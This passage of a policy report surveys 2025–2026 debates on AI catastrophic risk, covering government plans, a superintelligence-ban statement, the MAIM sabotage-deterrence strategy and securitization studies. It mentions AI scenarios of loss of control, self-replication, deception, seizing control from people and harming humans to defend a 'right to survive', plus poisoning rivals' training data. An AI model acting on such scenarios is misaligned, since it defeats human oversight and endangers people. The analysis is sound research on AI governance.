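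America's AI Action Plan gave more attention to danger than Vance's speech had suggested it would. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked the renamed center to test for them. It called for requiring federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of advanced models well, and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpreting and controlling them, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan thus treated as a matter of military reliability a problem that Bengio considers a possible route to human extinction. The research might be much the same, but a concern for reliability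 gives the military no reason to stop once the systems are dependable enough to use.

| | Dangers dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's January orders | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, as grounds for reporting | National security in general | Ideological bias; regulation |
| Vance's speech | Loss of control; biological weapons | Theft and misuse by hostile states | Censorship; foreign regulators |
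| British institute | Bias | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Fraud and child abuse images |
| American institute | Loss of control, as a named priority | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Chinese models; foreign regulation |
| AI Action Plan | Misinformation | Weapons; cyberattacks; unpredictable models | Backdoors and propaganda in foreign models |

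Britain narrowed its publicly stated concern while testing continued and funding for alignment grew. It retreated on legislation. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government introduced no such bill in 2025.

In the United States, testing narrowed, but policy as a whole weakened further. The federal government kept its interest in weapons and cyberattacks but gave up its only means of compelling companies to report them. California partly filled the gap in September with a law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, some of which involve a model escaping its developer's control. In a December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in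 court and described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The European Union's duties for the largest models had begun to apply in August, so by the end of 2025 the main binding rules on catastrophic risk came from the European Union and California.

### Whether nearer risks should come first

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defends the change of emphasis in Paris. It argues that officials should spend most of their time on more urgent harms because resources are limited and machines able to threaten humanity are a long way off. To support the claim that such machines are distant, it cites diminishing returns from training ever larger models and a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also finds "not a shred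 of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

This position is more careful than Vance's. Brookings accepts that developers cannot yet specify goals reliably, that building generally intelligent systems before they can would be "extremely risky", and that the danger must eventually be faced. The disagreement is about timing, which depends on how fast the technology moves. Later evidence went against the commentary on that point. By the end of 2025, the British institute was reporting that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The survey also supports the commentary less than it appears to, because developers were already adding new methods to plain scaling.

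Brookings repeats a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had answered years before that a better comparison was a project to move the human race to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe when they arrived. In April 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that people now counted as sceptics if they thought human-level AI was ten or twenty years away, and that even twenty years is short for a change of that size. LeCun, whom Brookings quotes in its support, expected it to take "years, maybe decades".

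Washington neglected the risk of extinction but did not give more attention to near-term harms such as bias and misinformation. The Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk.

### What Chinese officials and scholars wrote

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, studied how influential people in both countries described the worst dangers of AI. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for general AI, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" based on what they found. They prioritized officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. For the United States, they looked mainly at policymakers and congressional testimony.

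People in China and the United States expressed similar fears. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, a leading Chinese cybersecurity expert, warned of systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In the United States, Representative Don Beyer said that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. Scientists from both countries had also met privately and proposed red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

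Wasil and Durgin did not claim to be systematic, and they collected only statements that acknowledge extreme risks. Their study therefore shows that some prominent people held such views, but not how common the views were or how much they influenced policy. The selection is also uneven. Three of the five American quotations on safety come from members of Congress, while four of the seven Chinese ones come from scholars and the other three from a single document by a standards committee. One of those three tells companies to be cautious with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The other two are about forbidden content, such as material that incites the overthrow of the socialist system.

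The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the renaming in London would be hard to translate into Chinese. Chinese regulators can also use the word to cover both the survival of humanity and the survival of Communist Party rule, which makes it easy to misjudge how much of their work concerns human survival.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the United States released its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai at which China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan calls for AI to stay safe, reliable and controllable, and for risk assessment, tiered testing and shared information about threats. It does not describe what losing control would mean or suggest that people might not survive it. Much of the plan is about infrastructure, open-source models and help for poorer countries. Li also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

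The second document, a revision of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, came out on 15 September and is much more direct. The first version, from 2024, already included a future in which AI gathers resources, replicates, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. The revision kept this scenario and added the possibility of a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence. It listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate risk. It also added a principle that developers and officials should guard strictly against any loss of control that would threaten the survival and development of humanity.

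In 2023 Chinese officials had mentioned loss of control over AI but not human survival. In this framework, a standards committee under the internet regulator mentioned both, which comes close to a yes on the first question of this report's yardstick. However, the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It also did not slow China's adoption of AI. In August 2025 the State Council had already set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

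### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a new statement. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until two conditions are met:

1. there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably;
2. there is strong public support.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in 2023. The more surprising signatories came from outside the field and included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, national security adviser under Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands of others signed within days. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who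 had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, did not sign this one.

Their absence is easy to understand, because the new statement names an exceptional measure and the old one did not. The new statement also reverses the burden of proof, since the pause letter would have let developers resume after six months, while the prohibition would stop them from starting until most scientists and much of the public agreed. The institute published the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent of whom said that superintelligence should wait until scientists had proved it safe and controllable, or should never be built.

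Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The signatories did not say how a regulator would recognize a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, who would judge the scientific consensus, or what should happen to a country that refused to take part. In 2023, Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes as an answer to the last question, but few of the October signatories would have endorsed that.

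## 2025 and 2026: scholars and strategists debate a race to superintelligence

In November 2024, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to make the United States the first country to reach AGI. Over the next fifteen months, scholars and strategists argued about what China would do while the United States was building it, and whether winning the race would make a country safer. They disagreed mainly about what a state would gain from being the only one with superintelligence. Few spent long on whether superintelligence was possible.

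### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave the best-known answer. They argued that China would sabotage the American project, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their argument runs as follows:

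1. A state that alone had superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning that it could neutralize other states' nuclear weapons and dictate to them.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
3. A rival's project therefore threatens a state's survival whether it succeeds or fails.
4. Sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one.
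5. States will therefore sabotage any rival that tries for a monopoly, and a state that expects this will not try.

The third step is clever because it applies to leaders with opposite fears. A Chinese official has a reason to stop the Americans from building superintelligence whether the official thinks they would control it or fail to control it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the dangerous moment to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, one system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owners run 10,000 copies. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a recursion at full speed with present safeguards would probably end in loss of control. They fear that a government in a close race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather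 than lose. By comparison, they write, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the original Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

States would not begin with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often;
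3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but that it is unlikely to stay stable without help. The paper recommends that each side make its escalation ladder known, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. It also recommends that states improve their cyber weapons so that they do not need physical ones, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes. Finally, it proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, following the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, under which each superpower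 agreed to stay vulnerable to the other.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that attacks loses its own cities, whereas a state that races under MAIM loses its project and can start again somewhere better hidden. Deterrence theorists call the nuclear threat deterrence by punishment and the threat of sabotage deterrence by denial. The closest precedents for MAIM are plans to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and two that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are only partly encouraging. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines, but Iran replaced them and continued. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

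### Whether the threat would work

A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has examined the argument piece by piece. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces it to three claims. China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless; China would then attack the American project; and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three hold is

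0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about one in four. These are one analyst's judgements. He also counts the second claim as true only if attacks actually delay American AI by six months or more. That leaves out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the threat is so credible that nobody has to carry it out.

A state can only sabotage a project that it knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since at most AI companies a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Delaney also expects China to follow American work closely, but points out that observing a technology is easier than predicting its effects. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might watch the right laboratory and still underestimate what it is building. If progress were extremely fast,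 China would have no time to react, and if it were slow, the Americans might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM suits the cases in between, where the change takes months or a few years.

Nuclear tests were easier to detect because they released radioactive debris, and nothing comparable would reveal a superintelligence. American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the result.

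A government with good intelligence would still have to decide when to act. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event, a developer can add computing power and automate its research gradually, so that no one step seems worth a war. Delaney collects two answers. The first is that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know which drone flight would make a NATO country open fire, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. The second is that attacks would start at the bottom of the ladder, and the mild ones would show the other side where the limits were. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe setting thresholds as an open-ended problem that no technical fix will solve. They hope that inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.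 They still describe the attacks on their ladder in much more detail than the AI development that would trigger them.

The sabotage might also fail. A determined government could bury its data centres or spread the training of a model over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that an enemy could sabotage the site during construction. Their reply is persuasive about a single giant project, but American AI consists of many, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection RAND produced with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks the industry's size and variety already make it hard to attack effectively. He and Delaney add that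 China might prefer to follow closely behind and steal what it needed. If its spies could copy each new model, no American monopoly would form and China would have little reason to attack.

Some methods of sabotage could cause the loss of control they are meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could poison a rival's training data and corrupt its model weights. The Modern War Institute warns that large amounts of corrupted data could weaken the features that keep a superintelligence aligned with its owners' aims.

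American leaders would also have to believe the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Beijing has good reason to fear American retaliation. Climbing the escalation ladder gradually could show that China was serious, but the covert steps would not show this if the American company blamed its failed training run on a software bug. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often go wrong by themselves, because this gives saboteurs cover, but they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge.

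Delaney separates predicting that states will behave this way from recommending that they should. The recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to solve alignment without a long delay, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. People who answer these questions differently will want opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strictest security, so that rivals could monitor them. Someone who preferred an American victory would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Both could pay for research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

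### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They granted the two assumptions that they thought any case for racing needed: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and act to protect their own survival. They argued that if both assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

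The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, a well-informed Chinese government would have reason to attack before the Americans finished building it, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not bring full retaliation. The United States could avoid this only in three cases. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The Americans might keep the project secret, which is unlikely because it would need so much electricity and so many well-known scientists. Or China might think that it could win, which would mean a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead, with a few months to spare for safety work, is therefore the situation most likely to provoke an attack.

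A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for a loss of control, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give one country a decisive advantage. A system able to defeat every other army could presumably defeat its owner's too. And one country could pull that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave its engineers very little time to develop new ways of controlling it.

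The remaining danger they describe applies even if the engineers succeed. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their compatriots as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to save liberal democracy from China might therefore end it at home. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) makes the argument more bluntly, asking how courts could enforce a ruling against whoever controlled such a system.

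This argument works well against people who make both assumptions, including Aschenbrenner. It is weaker against those who, like Jeffrey Ding, expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, but they have little reason to race for superintelligence anyway. A supporter of racing could still reply that the dangers are real but tolerable. If a state had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it would get past all of them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Some leaders might accept those odds if they thought the alternative was to live at a rival's mercy.

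### A prize or a danger

Some people think a race would be terrible but inevitable. They usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think that states instead face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and will race only if it expects the other to race.

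An example with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose that the possible outcomes are worth this much to each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint pays when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

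A government should race unless it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. Two governments could therefore end up racing even if both prefer restraint. An inspection system would help by giving each more reason to trust the other.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*. The state should then race even if it is certain that its rival will not, and better inspection would not change its choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it differs from the previous game only in the value of having superintelligence when nobody else does. Aschenbrenner considers that value high because the winner could protect itself and impose safety rules on everyone. Katzke and Futerman think sole possession is dangerous, because the winner might already have started a war, lost control of the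 system or lost its own constitution.

In these terms, Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the prize for racing alone smaller. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it works and 1 if saboteurs ruin the project, and sabotage succeeds half the time. Racing alone is then worth (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 on average, which brings back the trust dilemma. The table does not include the chance that sabotage starts a war.

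Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspection need not be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less trust each side needs to hold back. Their printed payoffs, read in the order that fits their text, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9. But the more states fear being left behind, the more trust they need. Suppose that, in the table above, holding back alone is worth −8 instead of 0, because a rival with superintelligence would show no mercy. Restraint is then the better choice only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

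They give an example in which national and existential security can conflict. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence and endanger humanity, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, with results just as bad for the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival will build one, even though doing so puts everybody at risk. Sears was right that no state would outlive humanity, but a state may still judge another threat more likely. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 per cent would reverse the decision without requiring anyone to put humanity first.

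Inspectors' ability to provide that assurance is less certain than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They accept that ordinary military and civilian AI are too alike, and too widely used, for a general treaty, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its enormous data centres. Satellite images can show the buildings but not what the chips inside are doing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks special hardware and direct checks of software might eventually reveal this.

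### Whether AGI would cancel out nuclear weapons

The size of the prize depends partly on what AGI could do against a country with nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. The political scientist James Fearon quotes them in his own chapter for Kreps and colleagues. In plainer words, AGI might:

1. suddenly produce "wonder weapons" that give the first country to have them a large advantage;
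2. shift the global balance of power in some broader way;
3. enable people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
4. lead to artificial agents that threaten security themselves;
5. make relations between states less stable.

The case for racing relies on the wonder weapons and the shift of power. Fearon thinks that neither is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack, because neither would reverse the way nuclear weapons changed war. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy the cities first. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon argues that even if AGI made one great power far richer than another, the richer one still could not safely invade the other. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling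 match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk.

To escape from this, a country would need AGI to give it either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every weapon that could hit back. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 1,000 independent steps and that each was 99.9 per cent reliable. The chance that all of them worked would be

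0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and a single failure might cost the attacker a city. A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a frightened rival could smuggle bombs into the country in advance.

Fearon's argument assumes that the threatened state has time to adapt. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example of how it might not. Nuclear submarines deter because they are hard to find. In the example, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 navies would have a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. No defence ministry buys equipment at that speed. The example is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it speeds up only the search. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help those who are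 hiding as well, for instance with underwater drones that imitate a submarine or with fake satellite images. On that view the contest between hiders and finders would continue, but faster and with each side less sure who was ahead.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not believe him, and fear alone could make a state attack, as Geist and Lohn warned in 2018. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, and the Modern War Institute gives American officials similar advice. The institute also worries about how a frightened state might protect its ability to retaliate. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Other states that fear American missile defences could decide to automate more of their own command systems.

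Fearon is more worried about the third problem on RAND's list. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and to spread propaganda that destroys trust within societies. The United States and China might cooperate against the weapons, but they would struggle to police the underlying knowledge because it is so useful in medicine. He takes no position on the fourth problem, artificial agents that become a threat themselves. His main argument does not help with it, because an AI system has no cities to lose and may not be deterred by the threat of nuclear retaliation.

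### Speed and secrecy

The other contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster and more visible progress would shorten that period, and governments could then use AGI to simulate how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade, and so make fewer mistakes.

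Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months, but outside testers now typically get days or weeks to examine them. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. He wants common standards, independent checks, and penalties ranging from lost access to chips to the threat of force. He estimates that all of this would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI.

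Their disagreement is partly about dates. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she fears a generation of uncertainty. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it. Kreps's proposal also depends on governments being able to see one another's progress, and a race gives them a reason to hide it. She admits that a state could fall behind if it opens up and its rival does not, and suggests that both open up in small, verifiable steps.

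Mueller identifies three ways to prevent an attack on AI projects: protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the other side that it has nothing to fear. All three are sensible, but they interfere with one another. A country that fortifies its data centres looks as if it is preparing to win, but if it leaves them exposed to reassure its rival, it has less protection if reassurance fails. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend leaving data centres exposed, but Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, where private companies own them. He prefers measures that do not alarm anyone, such as getting better at tracing covert attacks.

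Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think secrecy leaves little hope for a conventional arms control treaty on AI. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military and civilian AI distinguishable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or technical markers in military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. The arrangement could make armed forces easier to observe, but it would do much less about a company that built a superintelligence for civilian customers.

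### OpenAI's open questions

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom was confident of predicting how AI would change relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, who wrote *Technology Roulette*, thought that military institutions might be unable to absorb AI, however good it became, and compared them to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

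The OpenAI team sorted the uncertainties by how AI might affect states: it could change deterrence and the use of force, which resources make a country powerful, and how well governments understand their situation. In the first group, they ask when AI will speed up militarily useful science. An answer would do much to settle the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Fearon. In the second, they ask whether computing power will become a decisive national resource, and how the cost of training and running the best models will change.

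OpenAI is better placed than most governments to answer some of these questions, since it knows what its own models cost and how much they help its researchers. It also has commercial reasons to keep some of those answers private. The question about cost matters for sabotage as well as for OpenAI's proposed inspectorate, because saboteurs would have far more targets to find if the most capable systems no longer needed huge data centres.

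## What studies of official language show about whose survival is at stake

People who argue about a race to superintelligence mostly assume that governments will put their own country first. Nathan Sears asked why governments do this even when a danger threatens everybody. He explained it partly by power and partly by language, and other researchers have since tried to measure the language.

### Why great powers fail to act for humanity

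Sears set out his theory in a University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). Humanity has no government that could declare an emergency on its behalf, so he studied the great powers, whose agreement or rivalry settles what happens instead. (In a separate paper he counted as a great power any state able to threaten humanity's existence, and found three: China, Russia and the United States.)

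Leaders who face such a danger hear two accounts of it. In what Sears called humanity securitization, everyone is threatened and states should restrain themselves together. In national securitization, the danger is that a rival will get ahead, and the remedy is to be stronger. Great powers can agree if the first account prevails. If the second does, they fear each other more than they fear the shared danger. Sears named three variables that decide which account wins:

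1. how stable the distribution of power among states is;
2. how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what their interests are;
3. what political leaders themselves believe about threats.

He studied three cases in detail. The first, international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, failed, and the theory easily explains why. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Moscow about controlling the bomb before anyone used it, and Churchill suspected him of leaking secrets. By 1946 the United States alone had the bomb, the Soviet Union was hurrying to build one, and the Baruch Plan for international control was never adopted. The balance of power was shifting, the scientists had little influence, and the leaders distrusted each other.

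The negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1968 to 1972, went much better. The nuclear balance was fairly steady by then, few American generals fought to keep biological weapons, and President Nixon was willing to give them up. The powers agreed on a ban, but the Soviet Union cheated, so it is hard to call the convention a clear success.

Sears wrote that macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a danger to humanity and proposes a way out, but states don't do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. He judged failure by results, so agreement alone is not enough. This standard is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If states removed a danger for purely selfish reasons, his definition would not count that as a failure, even though the view that humanity's survival was at stake never prevailed. Nixon's decision to give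 up biological weapons looks rather like such a case.

Another difficulty is the small number of cases. Sears surveyed several others, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change, but examined only three in full. In the first two of those three, the variables mostly favored the same outcome, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered.

His third case, AI since 2014, was unfinished. Sears presented the theory at a conference in Montreal on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He died in a fire there the next day, aged 35, before any head of government had warned about extinction from AI. Later events fit his theory reasonably well. The US policy reversal in January 2025 points to the third variable in particular, because it came on the day the new president took office.

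Other scholars have looked for causes that Sears left out. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. An article in the *European Journal of International Relations* builds on Sears to explain why states adopt dangerous technologies and then cannot get rid of them. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary, attributes this partly to early disagreement about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat. The author thinks the same may apply to AI. If so, governments could agree about the danger only after their armies and economies depended on the technology.

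### Threats and risks in American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for these accounts in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific groups, individual experts and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They chose texts that had appeared through established channels and whose writers had power or recognized expertise. For the government texts, they searched departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they kept some with conflicting views.

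They then marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk", with 1,135. That ranking means little by itself, because a government document had to discuss security or risk to get into the sample.

The more useful part of the study is about *how* officials discuss security. It relies on the distinction between threat and risk that Hobson and Corry applied to Sears's framework. Corry had drawn it in 2012 for climate change, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a later version:

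| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something that must survive | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something officials can manage and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | A balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

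Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's best example compares Biden's 2023 executive order with a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which they date to 2019. "Regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codes in the order and 3.3 per cent in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.6 per cent in the order and 10.7 per cent in the report. The commissioners also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that officials' language depends on the institution they work for, with defence and security bodies describing threats from adversaries and executive departments more often describing risks to manage.

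The language may also depend on who is president. Most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but an order that Trump signed in 2020 is an exception, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence inconclusive. There are too few texts to separate the president's effect from the institution's.

Government texts mostly named the nation as the thing to protect, while scientists more often named humanity. Both groups were split between the language of threat and the language of risk. The study classifies the one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction as describing a threat to humanity. It classifies statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists from China and the West, as describing a risk to humanity, because they recommend research and international governance without emergency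 powers.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to describe AI as a risk rather than a threat. They argue that the language of threat encourages governments to bypass normal decision-making and to spend on strategic interests at the expense of other needs, while risk management suits long-term planning and is easier for rival states to share. They admit that risk language can make people feel permanently insecure and accept constant monitoring. They want AI to become part of ordinary policy eventually, but think some measures would probably need securitization first, such as a government system to register and control every AI model above a certain capability.

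The argument is reasonable, but it rests on theory rather than on the counts, which measure what people wrote, not what happened afterwards. Their main example is also awkward for the argument. Biden's order was the model of risk-based language, but Trump cancelled it on the day he took office, which shows that a policy made through ordinary politics can be reversed the same way.

The counts also miss the wartime statute behind Biden's regulatory language, and they reveal even less about motives. An official may write about China because he is worried about it or because mentioning it helps persuade Congress to provide money. Some of the counts also reflect a document's subject. "Militarization" made up 43.7 per cent of the codes in a Congressional Research Service report, but a high share was to be expected in a briefing on AI and national security.

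### The same words in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

If officials within one government mean different things by security, officials in different governments may do so even more. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China for the years 2023 to 2025. These included Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, moved a window 15 terms wide along the text, and linked terms that shared a window more often than chance would predict. Their measure of association is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

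NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) ÷ (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share with both terms. The result ranges from −1 for terms that never appear together to 1 for terms that always do, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict. If two terms each appeared in 10 per cent of windows and both appeared in 5 per cent, the result would be log₂ 5 ÷ −log₂ 0.05, or about 0.54.

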